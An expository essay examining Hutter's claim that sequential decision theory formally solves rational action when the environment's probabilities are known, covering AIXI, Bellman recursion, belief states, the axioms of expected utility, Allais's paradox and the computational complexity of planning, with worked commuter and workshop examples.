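# Bayesian Rational Agents in Known Environments and the Question of a Theory of Intelligence

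## The claim that decision theory has solved rational action

Sequential decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose a series of actions when outcomes are uncertain and early choices affect later ones. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote that decision theory "formally solves the problem of rational agents in uncertain worlds", provided the agent has the true probabilities that govern its world. Hutter built on this claim to propose AIXI, an agent for worlds whose probabilities nobody knows in advance, by replacing the true probabilities with a substitute. Any strengths or flaws in the claim about the known case therefore carry over to AIXI.

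Hutter repeated the sentence for more than a decade, with small changes. The first version requires the "true environmental prior probability distribution". The word "prior" is missing from his December 2000 technical report, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, and from the 2001 conference paper that followed it, but returns in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), which he posted online in 2007. By 2009, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, he also named the tool, Bellman's equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. The boldest version, in Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), states without conditions that decision theory "solves the problem of choosing optimal actions", and that together with an optimal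 method of learning from observation it can produce intelligence.

Much of the claim's meaning depends on the word "formally". In a footnote to the 2000 paper, Hutter explains that by a formal solution he means a rigorous mathematical definition that uniquely specifies the solution, not a program. His later text gives a reason for wanting such a definition. With unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess would be trivial, because the rules define winning and a machine could go through every possible game. Hutter argues that driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because it is already hard to say exactly what the task is.

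### The terms, in one example

A commuter has to reach work by nine on Monday and Tuesday, and each morning she can take the bus or ride her bicycle. She is the agent, who chooses the actions. The environment is everything that responds to those actions, including the bus company, the traffic and the weather. Mathematically, it is just a probability for each possible response, given everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. Each response consists of an observation, such as when the bus arrived, and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. Here the reward is 1 if she gets to work on time and 0 if she is late.

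The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. "Always take the bus" is a policy, and so is "take the bus on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if it was punctual". *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the same definition and adds that a policy may pursue its goal imperfectly.

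The value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it after a given history. (In longer problems, later rewards are often discounted, meaning that they count for less.) Suppose the bicycle gets the commuter to work on time with probability 0.6 on either day, whatever the bus does. The bus is punctual on both days with probability 0.65, on Monday only with probability 0.10, on Tuesday only with probability 0.10, and on neither day with probability 0.15. "Always take the bus" then has a 0.75 chance of getting her to work on time each morning, so its value is 1.5. The conditional policy has the same 0.75 chance on Monday. Its expected reward on Tuesday is 0.65 from the case in which the bus is punctual on both days, plus 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 from the case in which Monday's bus was late and she cycles. Its value is 1.55, and no other policy does better.

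An informed agent, which Hutter calls AIμ, knows the environment's true distribution μ and maximises expected reward under it. Here the informed agent follows the conditional policy. It knows μ but not what will happen, so it can still learn from its history. For example, a late bus on Monday lowers the chance of a punctual one on Tuesday from 75% to 40%.

If the commuter moves to a town where she does not know which table of probabilities describes the buses, she can assign a probability to each table she considers possible before her first commute. Each table describes a possible environment, and the probabilities she assigns to them are her prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes the general method, which weights each candidate environment by its prior probability and adds them into a single mixture environment. The agent that acts optimally in the mixture is Bayes-optimal,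 meaning that it has the highest expected reward under its own prior, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose candidates are all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate.

### Two readings of a known distribution

Hutter allows two readings of what it means to know μ. The world may be random in the way μ describes, so that whether the bus is late is a matter of chance. Or the world may be deterministic, and μ represents the agent's uncertainty about it. On that reading, the depot fixed a roster on Sunday night that determines what happens on both mornings. The commuter has not seen it, and the numbers 0.65, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15 are how likely she thinks each of the four possible rosters is. Hutter also allows combinations of the two readings.

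The arithmetic comes out the same. Let *q* stand for one deterministic environment, a function that turns a sequence of actions *y* into a sequence of responses *x*, and let μ(*q*) be the probability that *q* is the actual one. The probability of meeting with responses *x* after actions *y* is then the sum over every *q* that would produce them:

$$\mu(x \mid y) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(y)=x} \mu(q)$$

The bus is on time on Monday in two of the four rosters, and their probabilities, 0.65 and 0.10, add up to the 0.75 from before. Hutter showed in 2000 that an agent defined over whole functions *q* chooses the same actions as one defined over step-by-step probabilities, and he remarks in that paper that "the interpretation does not matter in the following".

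Whether μ describes randomness in the world or the agent's uncertainty doesn't affect which action to choose, but it does affect what "optimal" means. If the world is random in the way μ describes, no other policy can be expected to collect more than the informed agent's over many repetitions of the same two mornings. If μ is a measure of uncertainty, the agent does best only according to its beliefs, which may be inaccurate. The depot may have written down two late mornings, in which case the commuter would have done better to cycle on both days. On this second reading, a "known distribution" is itself a prior over deterministic worlds, which may be why the word "prior" appears in some versions of Hutter's sentence and not in others.

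In his 2003 text, Hutter no longer leaves the matter open. He assumes that μ "describes the true stochastic behavior of the environment", and he moves the agent that has only beliefs to his treatment of unknown environments. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also separate the two in their notation, where μ is the true environment and ν can also stand for the agent's belief distribution. The difference appears again in how *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes the optimality of AIXI. According to the report, AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every individual environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, which is the prior AIXI uses.

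### What Hutter claims for the known case

Hutter claims very little for the mathematics in the part of his theory that deals with a known μ. In 2000 he wrote, "There is nothing remarkable or new here", and described it as the essence of sequential decision theory in a new notation. The 2003 version repeats "nothing remarkable". In the simplest case, the environment is deterministic and the agent knows it completely, and he says that this unrealistic assumption has trivialised everything.

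The larger claim depends on the premise that every problem in artificial intelligence can be stated as maximising expected reward. According to Hutter, this means that solving the maximisation problem formally solves them all, if μ is known. He supports the premise by arguing that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as the pursuit of a goal, but no theorem establishes this. A reader can accept every equation about the informed agent and still doubt that driving, conversation or scientific work fits this form without losing something.

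Hutter then names two major problems that the known case leaves unsolved. The first is that the true distribution is usually unknown, which he addresses with AIXI. The second is computation, which he addresses with a version of AIXI that limits running time and program length.

### Four conditions and four tasks

Hutter's pair of open problems does not cover everything that the optimality of the informed agent takes for granted. There are four conditions:

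- The agent knows the distribution. It has the correct probability for every response after every history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, sees no problem of principle in finding the best action as long as μ is also computable and the actions, the observations and the number of steps are finite.
- The reward is given. A number arrives from outside along with each observation, and the agent only has to collect as much of it as possible. Wyeth and Hutter treat this as a real restriction, since it leaves out agents whose goals are anything other than an external reward signal.
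- Computation is free. The ideal policy, as *From Grind to Grasp* has it, maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. Thinking costs no time and no reward, however long it takes.
- The agent stands outside its environment. Hutter models the two as separate machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can damage, copy or rewrite the agent's reasoning.

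The result holds under these conditions, but whether it amounts to a theory of intelligence also depends on what people want such a theory to do. They want at least four things. A theory can specify the goal by defining exactly which behaviour would be best. It can supply a procedure that a real machine can carry out to reach that behaviour or come near it. It can explain why existing programs succeed in one place and fail in another. Or it can predict a system's capability, meaning what the system can do with its data, time and computing power.

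Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. A definition of perfect chess determines the best move in every position, but it gives no method for finding that move before the clock runs out. Nor could anyone work out from the definition alone whether a particular program on a particular laptop will beat a particular grandmaster.

Hutter's 2000 footnote about a unique definition concerns the task of specifying the goal. His later language is more ambitious. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI "complete", meaning that its definition leaves nothing essential unspecified. He contrasts it with the general rational-agent framework and with Bayesian statistics, which both have gaps to fill (Bayesian statistics, for instance, leaves the choice of prior open). He also describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than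 an algorithm". On prediction, Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, from the speed of light to the halting problem (no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop). They add that these limits do not easily show whether a concrete feat, such as simulating a full human brain, is possible.

The complaint that a theory of this kind lacks practical implementations can mean that nobody has built a general agent that copes with any computable environment, as the theory describes. AIXI itself cannot run on any computer, and Genewein and colleagues consider practical algorithms that scale still elusive. The complaint can also mean that no working program exists at all, but that is a much stronger claim, and small programs are evidence against it. In 2012 Hutter reported that a scaled-down approximation of AIXI had learned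 noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker, by trial and error without being given the rules. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) includes algorithms for readers to implement and links to code in Java and C.

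## Optimal action when the environment's probabilities are known

An agent that knows μ can find the best policy by exhaustive search, which is simple but can be slow. It lists every policy, calculates the expected total reward of each and keeps the one with the highest. Suppose the commuter learns only whether she got to work on time each morning. A policy then specifies one action for Monday and one action for Tuesday for each of Monday's two possible outcomes. These three choices between bus and bicycle give eight policies. The best is the conditional policy, with a value of 1.55.

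Hutter defines the informed agent by the same kind of comparison. In a single deterministic environment *q*, a policy produces exactly one history and one total reward. If the actions, the responses and the number of steps are all finite, there are finitely many policies to compare. When the agent does not know which *q* it faces, it averages each policy's total reward over the candidates, weighted by μ(*q*). As the history grows, the agent averages only over those *q* that would have produced it, and rescales their weights to sum to one. This rescaling is Bayes' rule, which is also how the commuter learns from a late bus on Monday.

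### From a list to a recursion

The list of policies soon becomes unmanageable. Over five mornings a policy specifies 31 choices, which gives more than two billion policies. Backward recursion finds a best policy without listing them all, by starting at the last decision and working back to the first.

If Monday's bus was late, Tuesday's bus has a 0.4 chance of getting the commuter in on time and the bicycle has a 0.6 chance, so that situation is worth 0.6. If Monday's bus was on time, Tuesday's bus has a chance of 0.65/0.75, so that situation is worth about 0.867. Taking the bus on Monday is therefore worth 0.75 × (1 + 0.867) + 0.25 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.55. Cycling on Monday is worth 0.6 for that day plus 0.75 for taking the bus on Tuesday, or 1.35, so she takes the bus on Monday.

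The general rule is:

$$V^*(h)=\max_a \sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r(e)+V^*(hae)\,\bigr]$$

In this equation, *h* is the history so far, *a* is a possible next action, *e* is a possible response from the environment, and *r*(*e*) is the reward in that response. The probability of *e* after history *h* and action *a* is μ(*e* | *h*, *a*). The history *hae* is *h* followed by *a* and *e*, and *V*\* is the expected total reward after a given history if the agent acts optimally from then on. The sum averages over the possible responses to each action, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average. No reward remains after the final step, so *V*\* is zero there and the calculation can start from that point.

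The recursion gives the same answer as the list because choices in one branch of the future do not affect rewards in another. Expected total reward is a sum with one term for each possible course of events, and what the commuter does after a late bus changes only the terms in which the bus is late. She can therefore choose the best action in each branch separately, and together those choices form an optimal policy.

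Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter, derives the equation by starting with the value of an arbitrary policy, written as a sum over all futures. He splits off the first reward, which leaves the same kind of sum one step later, and then replaces the average over the policy's own actions with a maximum. Written out in full, the result alternates between maximum and average up to the horizon. Legg describes it as "a brute force search through all possible futures".

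Legg also shows that optimal behaviour depends on how rewards are added up. He compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every step with one that earns 0.1 for 90 steps while it looks for the best behaviour, then 1 in every later step. The first has collected 50 after 100 steps and 500 after 1,000, while the second has collected 19 and 919. If each step's reward is given a fixed fraction α of the previous step's weight, the second agent has the higher total over an unlimited number of steps only when α exceeds about 0.991. Neither the environment nor the rewards determine α, so somebody has to choose it before "optimal" has a definite meaning.

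### States and beliefs

A history gets longer with every step, but often most of it doesn't matter. In a Markov decision process, the environment is always in some state that the agent can see, and the probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on that state and the action. Two histories that end in the same state then have the same future, so the agent can attach values to states instead of histories. With a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the recursion becomes Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

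$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that state *s′* comes next. Wei (2024) notes in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that a discounted process without a final step always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If the process stops at a fixed time, the agent may also need to know how much time is left.

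Hutter reverses this reduction by treating each complete history as a state. Any environment then fits Bellman's equation, even if the agent can't see everything that matters or the rules change over time. But each state occurs at most once in a lifetime, so the agent loses the small set of recurring states that makes the equation useful in practice.

Many problems lie between the two. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the environment has states of the convenient kind, but the agent sees only observations that depend on them, much as a mechanic hears a rattle and cannot see the crack. The latest observation is not enough for acting well, because earlier ones may also carry information about the hidden state. The agent can, however, compress its history into a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given everything it has done and observed. After action *a* and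 observation *o′*, it replaces the old belief *b* with a new one:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P(o'\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts the new hidden state. The factor in front corrects this prediction using the observation, and ∝ means that the agent then rescales the numbers to sum to one.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes this compression as lossless, meaning that an agent that keeps only its belief can do as well as one that remembers everything. The hidden state determines the probabilities of all later rewards and observations, so the past matters only through what it reveals about that state. Other summaries can also work. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) requires that the agent can update the summary from its previous value, the latest action and the latest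 observation, and that the summary gives the same state probabilities as the full history.

Since the agent always knows its own belief, the partly observed process has become a fully observed one whose states are beliefs. Wei points out that the only randomness in this new process comes from the next observation, because the update is deterministic. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the advantage that a belief over *X* hidden states always has *X* entries, while the record of past observations keeps growing. But the agent has to deal with a continuum of possible beliefs, even if the machine has only two hidden states.

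The construction goes back to Karl Johan Åström in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the methods from operations research to artificial intelligence. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) applies the same idea to planning with large language models.

### What an inspection is worth

A workshop manager has a machine that is faulty with probability 0.3. Running it pays 10 if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty, so the expected payoff of running it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Repairing it first pays 4 whether or not it is faulty. Before deciding, she can also pay 1 for an inspection that is correct nine times in ten.

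The inspector will report "sound" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "faulty" with probability 0.34. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after each report:

| Situation | Probability | Chance of a fault | Value of running | Value of repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | – | 0.30 | 1 | 4 |
| Report: sound | 0.66 | 0.045 | 8.64 | 4 |
| Report: faulty | 0.34 | 0.794 | −13.82 | 4 |

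She will run the machine after a good report and repair it after a bad one. Inspecting first therefore has an expected value of 0.66 × 8.64 + 0.34 × 4 − 1 = 6.06, which is higher than for running or repairing the machine without inspecting it.

The calculation includes no separate reward for gaining information. Before its cost is subtracted, the inspection raises the value of the manager's position from 4 to 7.06, only because she acts differently on the two reports. If the payoff from repairing were 9 instead of 4, she would repair the machine even after a good report, since running it would then be worth only 8.64. She would learn just as much from the inspection, but she would lose the 1 she spent on it. Inspecting a machine from a very reliable batch would also be a waste. If the chance of a fault were 2%, a bad report would raise it only to about 16%, below the 20% above which repairing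 is better than running with the original payoffs, so she would run the machine after either report.

Wei, following the decision analyst Ronald Howard, defines the value of information as the difference in value between the optimal policy and the plan of a naive agent who assumes she will never update her beliefs. A naive manager would see no benefit in the inspection and repair at once, so the value of information here is 6.06 − 4 = 2.06. Wei uses this definition to examine active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which the agent's objective includes an explicit term for expected information gain. In his analysis, an active-inference agent plans much like the naive manager, and the extra term partly makes up for its failure to foresee its own updates. He also warns that the term can distract the agent from the task. In the variant where repairing pays 9, an agent that puts enough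 weight on information gain would still pay the inspector.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule will always look at free evidence before deciding, because at worst the evidence leaves its choice unchanged.

### Optimal by construction

Hutter calls the informed agent's optimality "obvious by construction", because he defines the agent as the policy with the highest expected reward. One must still prove that the recursion finds a best policy from the list and that a belief can replace a history. Legg does not consider this agent intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and the agent's designer built it for only one.

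The construction also gives no reason why an agent should rank policies by their *expected* reward. The manager could instead choose the action with the best worst case, which is to repair without an inspection and guarantees her a reward of 4. The recursion doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four axioms:

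- Completeness. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
- Continuity. If *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence. If *B* is at least as good as *A*, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them with the same third option *C* in the same proportions.

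Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when a utility function can assign each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

We can derive such a function from the manager's preferences. Suppose she is indifferent between repairing the machine and running one with a 20% chance of a fault. If a good run counts as 10 and a breakdown as −20, then repairing must count as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

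In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. His agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads more likely, and Savage turned this idea into a theorem. He assumed that preferences are complete and transitive, and that an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which both have the same outcome (the "sure-thing principle", his counterpart to independence). He also assumed that an outcome is equally desirable in every state and that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Two technical axioms require that the agent is not indifferent to everything and that it can divide the states finely enough. Preferences that satisfy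 these axioms determine a utility function and a single probability function. If μ is read as a measure of the agent's uncertainty, an observer could then in principle recover μ from the agent's choices.

### From "can be represented" to "ought"

Both theorems conclude that an agent *can be represented as* maximising expected utility. The utility function summarises preferences the agent already has. We derive the number 4 from the manager's indifference at a 20% risk, and she can have that preference without ever having calculated an expected value.

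The claim that she *ought* to maximise expected utility requires another premise, that rationality requires the axioms. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone is happy to swap *A* for *B* and *B* for *C*, but strictly prefers *A* to *C*. She will make both swaps, then pay to get *A* back, which leaves her where she began, minus the fee, and the cycle can repeat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar argument about beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer her bets that look fair to her but together are certain to lose her money. Some critics doubt that being open to such a loss always shows irrationality.

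An agent that satisfies every axiom may still not be acting rationally in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the puzzle that preferences can be consistent in many ways, and surely not all of them amount to choosing the means to one's true ends. For example, a manager could consistently prefer wrecked machines to working ones without breaking any axiom.

The theorems support maximising expected reward only if the reward is already a utility. They derive a utility from the agent's preferences, whereas the informed agent is given its reward from outside. Suppose the manager's payoffs are in thousands of pounds and a loss of £20,000 would close the workshop. If she inspects first, there is still a 3% chance that she gets a good report and runs a faulty machine. She may well prefer the repair, whose payoff is certain, even though inspecting has the higher expected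 payoff in pounds. That preference is consistent with the axioms.

The theorems assign utilities to outcomes, which here would be entire histories. The four axioms do not imply that a history's utility is the sum of separate rewards for its steps, so adding up rewards over time requires a further assumption.

### Allais's choices and incomparable options

Independence is the axiom most often under attack. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to consider two pairs of lotteries, each decided by drawing one of 100 tickets. The encyclopedia uses these amounts:

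| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. They don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they are willing to accept one more losing ticket for a chance at a bigger prize.

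No utility function fits this pair of choices. Preferring L2 to L1 means that *u*(2,400) exceeds 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400) + 0.01 *u*(0). Subtracting 0.66 *u*(2,400) from both sides leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring L3 to L4 gives the reverse inequality. The last column is the same for both lotteries in each pair, so the independence axiom requires people to ignore it. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4.

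One reply is to keep the axiom and describe the outcomes differently. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing in a long shot, and the philosopher John Broome argues that if this difference rationally matters, the two are different outcomes. If the description of L1 includes this regret, the contradiction disappears. But similar redescriptions can make almost any choice consistent with the axiom, however odd, and a theory that no choice can violate can't guide decisions. Defenders of the theory can answer by limiting which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, but then they need a separate theory of which preferences are reasonable. Alternatively, they can accept the objection and treat expected utility as a way of organising what someone believes and wants.

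Other theories give up the axiom. In Lara Buchak's 2013 theory, the weight of an outcome can depend on the gamble's other possible outcomes, through a function that describes how willing a person is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson proposed a rival theory in 2024, in which attitudes to risk can vary with the stakes. Both theories allow Allais's choices without relabelling the outcomes. If either is right, an agent can be fully rational without maximising expected utility.

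Completeness raises a different difficulty, because it requires a rational agent to be able to compare any two outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Economists who equate preference with choice can reply that people do choose when they have to, but then preferences can't explain choices. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and many of them think an agent can rationally have no judgement on such a pair. Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself.

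Gaps in belief have similar effects. Suppose the manager can say only that the chance of a fault is between 0.1 and 0.3, and no inspector is available. Running the machine is then worth 7 at the lowest probability and 1 at the highest, while repairing is worth 4, so neither option is better at every probability she considers possible. Under a cautious rule, she picks the option with the highest minimum value, which is repairing. The later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls that rule arguably much too cautious because it considers only the worst case, and describes several alternatives without settling on one.

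This problem cannot arise for the informed agent, because its rewards are single numbers and its μ is a single distribution, so any two policies can be compared. If either condition fails, the recursion no longer has a single value to pass back from each branch.

Critics also object to continuity because it implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy street to pick up a $10 bill.

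### Small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, which are simplified decision problems that leave out most of what could happen, and did not offer it as a guide to a whole life. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the limit, the first would have a person decide in advance what to do in every possible situation, which Savage thought ridiculous. He admitted that he had no general criterion for choosing small worlds.

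The informed agent takes the proverb "look before you leap" literally, because its policy fixes an action for every possible history over its entire lifetime. Savage declined to apply his axioms on this scale, so anyone who uses them to defend the agent is applying them more broadly than he did.

Small worlds are also hard to build. Someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend will like lemonade better in hot weather. The outcome "I drink lemonade" is therefore not equally desirable in every state, and has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's proof needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. The more detail the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible acts the agent has to rank.

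Savage's states also have to be independent of what the agent does. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to eighty" as a state, because smoking affects how likely it is. She needs states that describe how her body would react to smoking and to quitting. Hutter's deterministic environments have this form, since each *q* specifies a response to every sequence of actions and the agent's choice does not change which *q* is true. In this respect the informed agent fits Savage's framework well. Jeffrey's alternative theory makes the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so the smoker can describe her problem as she sees it. It also does not need the impossible acts, but preferences no longer determine a unique probability function, and two functions that fit the same preferences may differ on which of two events is more likely.

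Finally, a decision-maker may not have thought of all the states. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø argue that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between her old probabilities should stay the same, though others have criticised this rule. Assuming that μ is known excludes the problem, because every response the environment can give is already on the agent's list.

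### Whether a plan binds later choices

An informed agent with a fixed lifetime never has a reason to depart from its plan, because the rest of the plan is still optimal after any history that can occur. Hutter notes that this can fail if the horizon moves forward with time. Suppose an agent always counts only the rewards of today and tomorrow, and can collect a prize once. The prize is worth 1 today and grows by 2 every day. Today the agent compares 1 now with 3 tomorrow and plans to collect tomorrow. Tomorrow it compares 3 with 5 and waits again, and because this repeats every day, it never collects the prize.

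Preferences that change over time cause the same kind of trouble. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay. A naïve Ulysses assumes that he can follow any plan, sails past unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will want later and has his crew tie him to the mast. The sophisticated approach is backward reasoning, except that it uses what the later self will choose, even if the present self disapproves.

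Allais's preferences lead to a conflict even if the person herself doesn't change. Suppose she first learns whether her ticket is among numbers 35 to 100, where the prize is the same whatever she does, and chooses only if it is not. She then chooses between a certain $2,400 and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Her options are the same in both games, whether tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400, as in the first, or nothing, as in the second. But in advance, she prefers the certain sum in the first game and the gamble in the second. If she considers only the outcomes still possible, she will choose the same option in both games and so go against her own plan in one of them.

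Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who both defend preferences of this kind, reply that she should stick to the plan, an approach called resolute choice. The objection is that a person who chooses against her preferences to follow a plan seems not to have had those preferences. If she values keeping her commitments, the description of the outcomes should include that value.

Peter Hammond used the conflict to argue for expected utility. He showed that among agents who reason backwards, only those who maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule can count on carrying out whatever plan looks best at the start. Machina and McClennen reject the premise about backward reasoning. Teddy Seidenfeld rejects Hammond's notion of consistency and proposes a subtler test. Agents with incomplete preferences can pass this test, but agents who violate only independence cannot.

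The dispute also affects the value of information. Suppose the person with Allais's preferences would take the certain $2,400 once she knew that her ticket was one of the first 34. In the game where the other tickets pay nothing, she has a reason to pay to avoid being told, so that she can commit to the gamble beforehand. By Good's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser would never do this. Buchak defends such payments by separating what is rational to believe from what is rational to do. Such an agent can still reason backwards from its own predicted choices, but it may reach a different plan from the one it would have picked from the full list of policies.

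## How hard the optimal action is to compute

Given unlimited computation, backward recursion finds an optimal policy for any finite problem whose probabilities the agent knows. With limited computation, even a modest problem can be infeasible. Suppose an agent can choose among 10 actions at each step, the environment can respond to each in 10 ways, and the task lasts 20 steps. Each step multiplies the number of histories by 100, so the full tree has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ branches. A computer that examined a billion billion branches per second would need about 300 trillion years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

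Listing every policy would take far longer still, but even the recursion has to visit every history.

### Why states help, and why they multiply

If the environment is a Markov decision process, the agent can merge all histories that end in the same state instead of examining them one by one. Suppose the task above has 1,000 states, and each action can lead to 10 of them. For each of the 20 steps and each of the 1,000 states, the agent compares 10 actions and averages over 10 possible next states for each action. This takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 2 million small calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

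Computing the optimal action is hard because realistic descriptions produce many states. The workshop manager's single machine is either sound or faulty, so it has two states. A workshop with 10 such machines has 1,024 states, because each additional machine doubles the number. With 30 machines there are more than a billion, and with 100 about 10³⁰. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The manager can describe 100 machines on a few sheets of paper, but nobody can build a table with a row for each of their states.

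### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, classified the planning problem according to what the agent can see. The description here is the complete list of states, actions and probabilities, and the usual form of the question is whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. Together with a later result for unlimited horizons, their findings look like this:

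| What the agent sees | Number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Finite or infinite | P-complete |
| Nothing | Finite | NP-complete |
| Partial observations | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing, or partial observations | Infinite | Undecidable |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For fully observed processes, the recursion and related methods are efficient in the number of states, but because the problem is complete for P, adding many processors is unlikely to speed them up dramatically. Parallel computation helps a lot if the environment is deterministic.

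NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. An agent that sees nothing has to commit to a fixed list of actions. Checking a list is easy because it only requires following the probabilities forward, but there are exponentially many possible lists.

With partial observations, a plan must include an action for each possible sequence of observations, so even writing it down can take exponential space. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning is in PSPACE because a computer can explore one possible future at a time and reuse the memory. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Most researchers believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that partly observed planning has no polynomial-time solution depends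 on that belief.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent in a partly observed process probably cannot follow an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several kinds of partly observed process, there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Restricting the agent to policies short enough to write down makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the restricted problem in NP^PP, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE, so it is probably still intractable in the worst case.

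All these results assume that the states are already listed. If the problem is instead described compactly, as in the manager's few sheets of paper, the difficulty generally rises exponentially. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* gives an example that goes from polynomial to exponential time. It is proven that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time solution, so this increase in difficulty doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* describes optimal policies for some very succinct descriptions as "provably not computable" in polynomial time.

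### When unlimited computing power is not enough

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, however much time and memory it has. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it is undecidable whether a probabilistic planning problem with no limit on plan length has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold.

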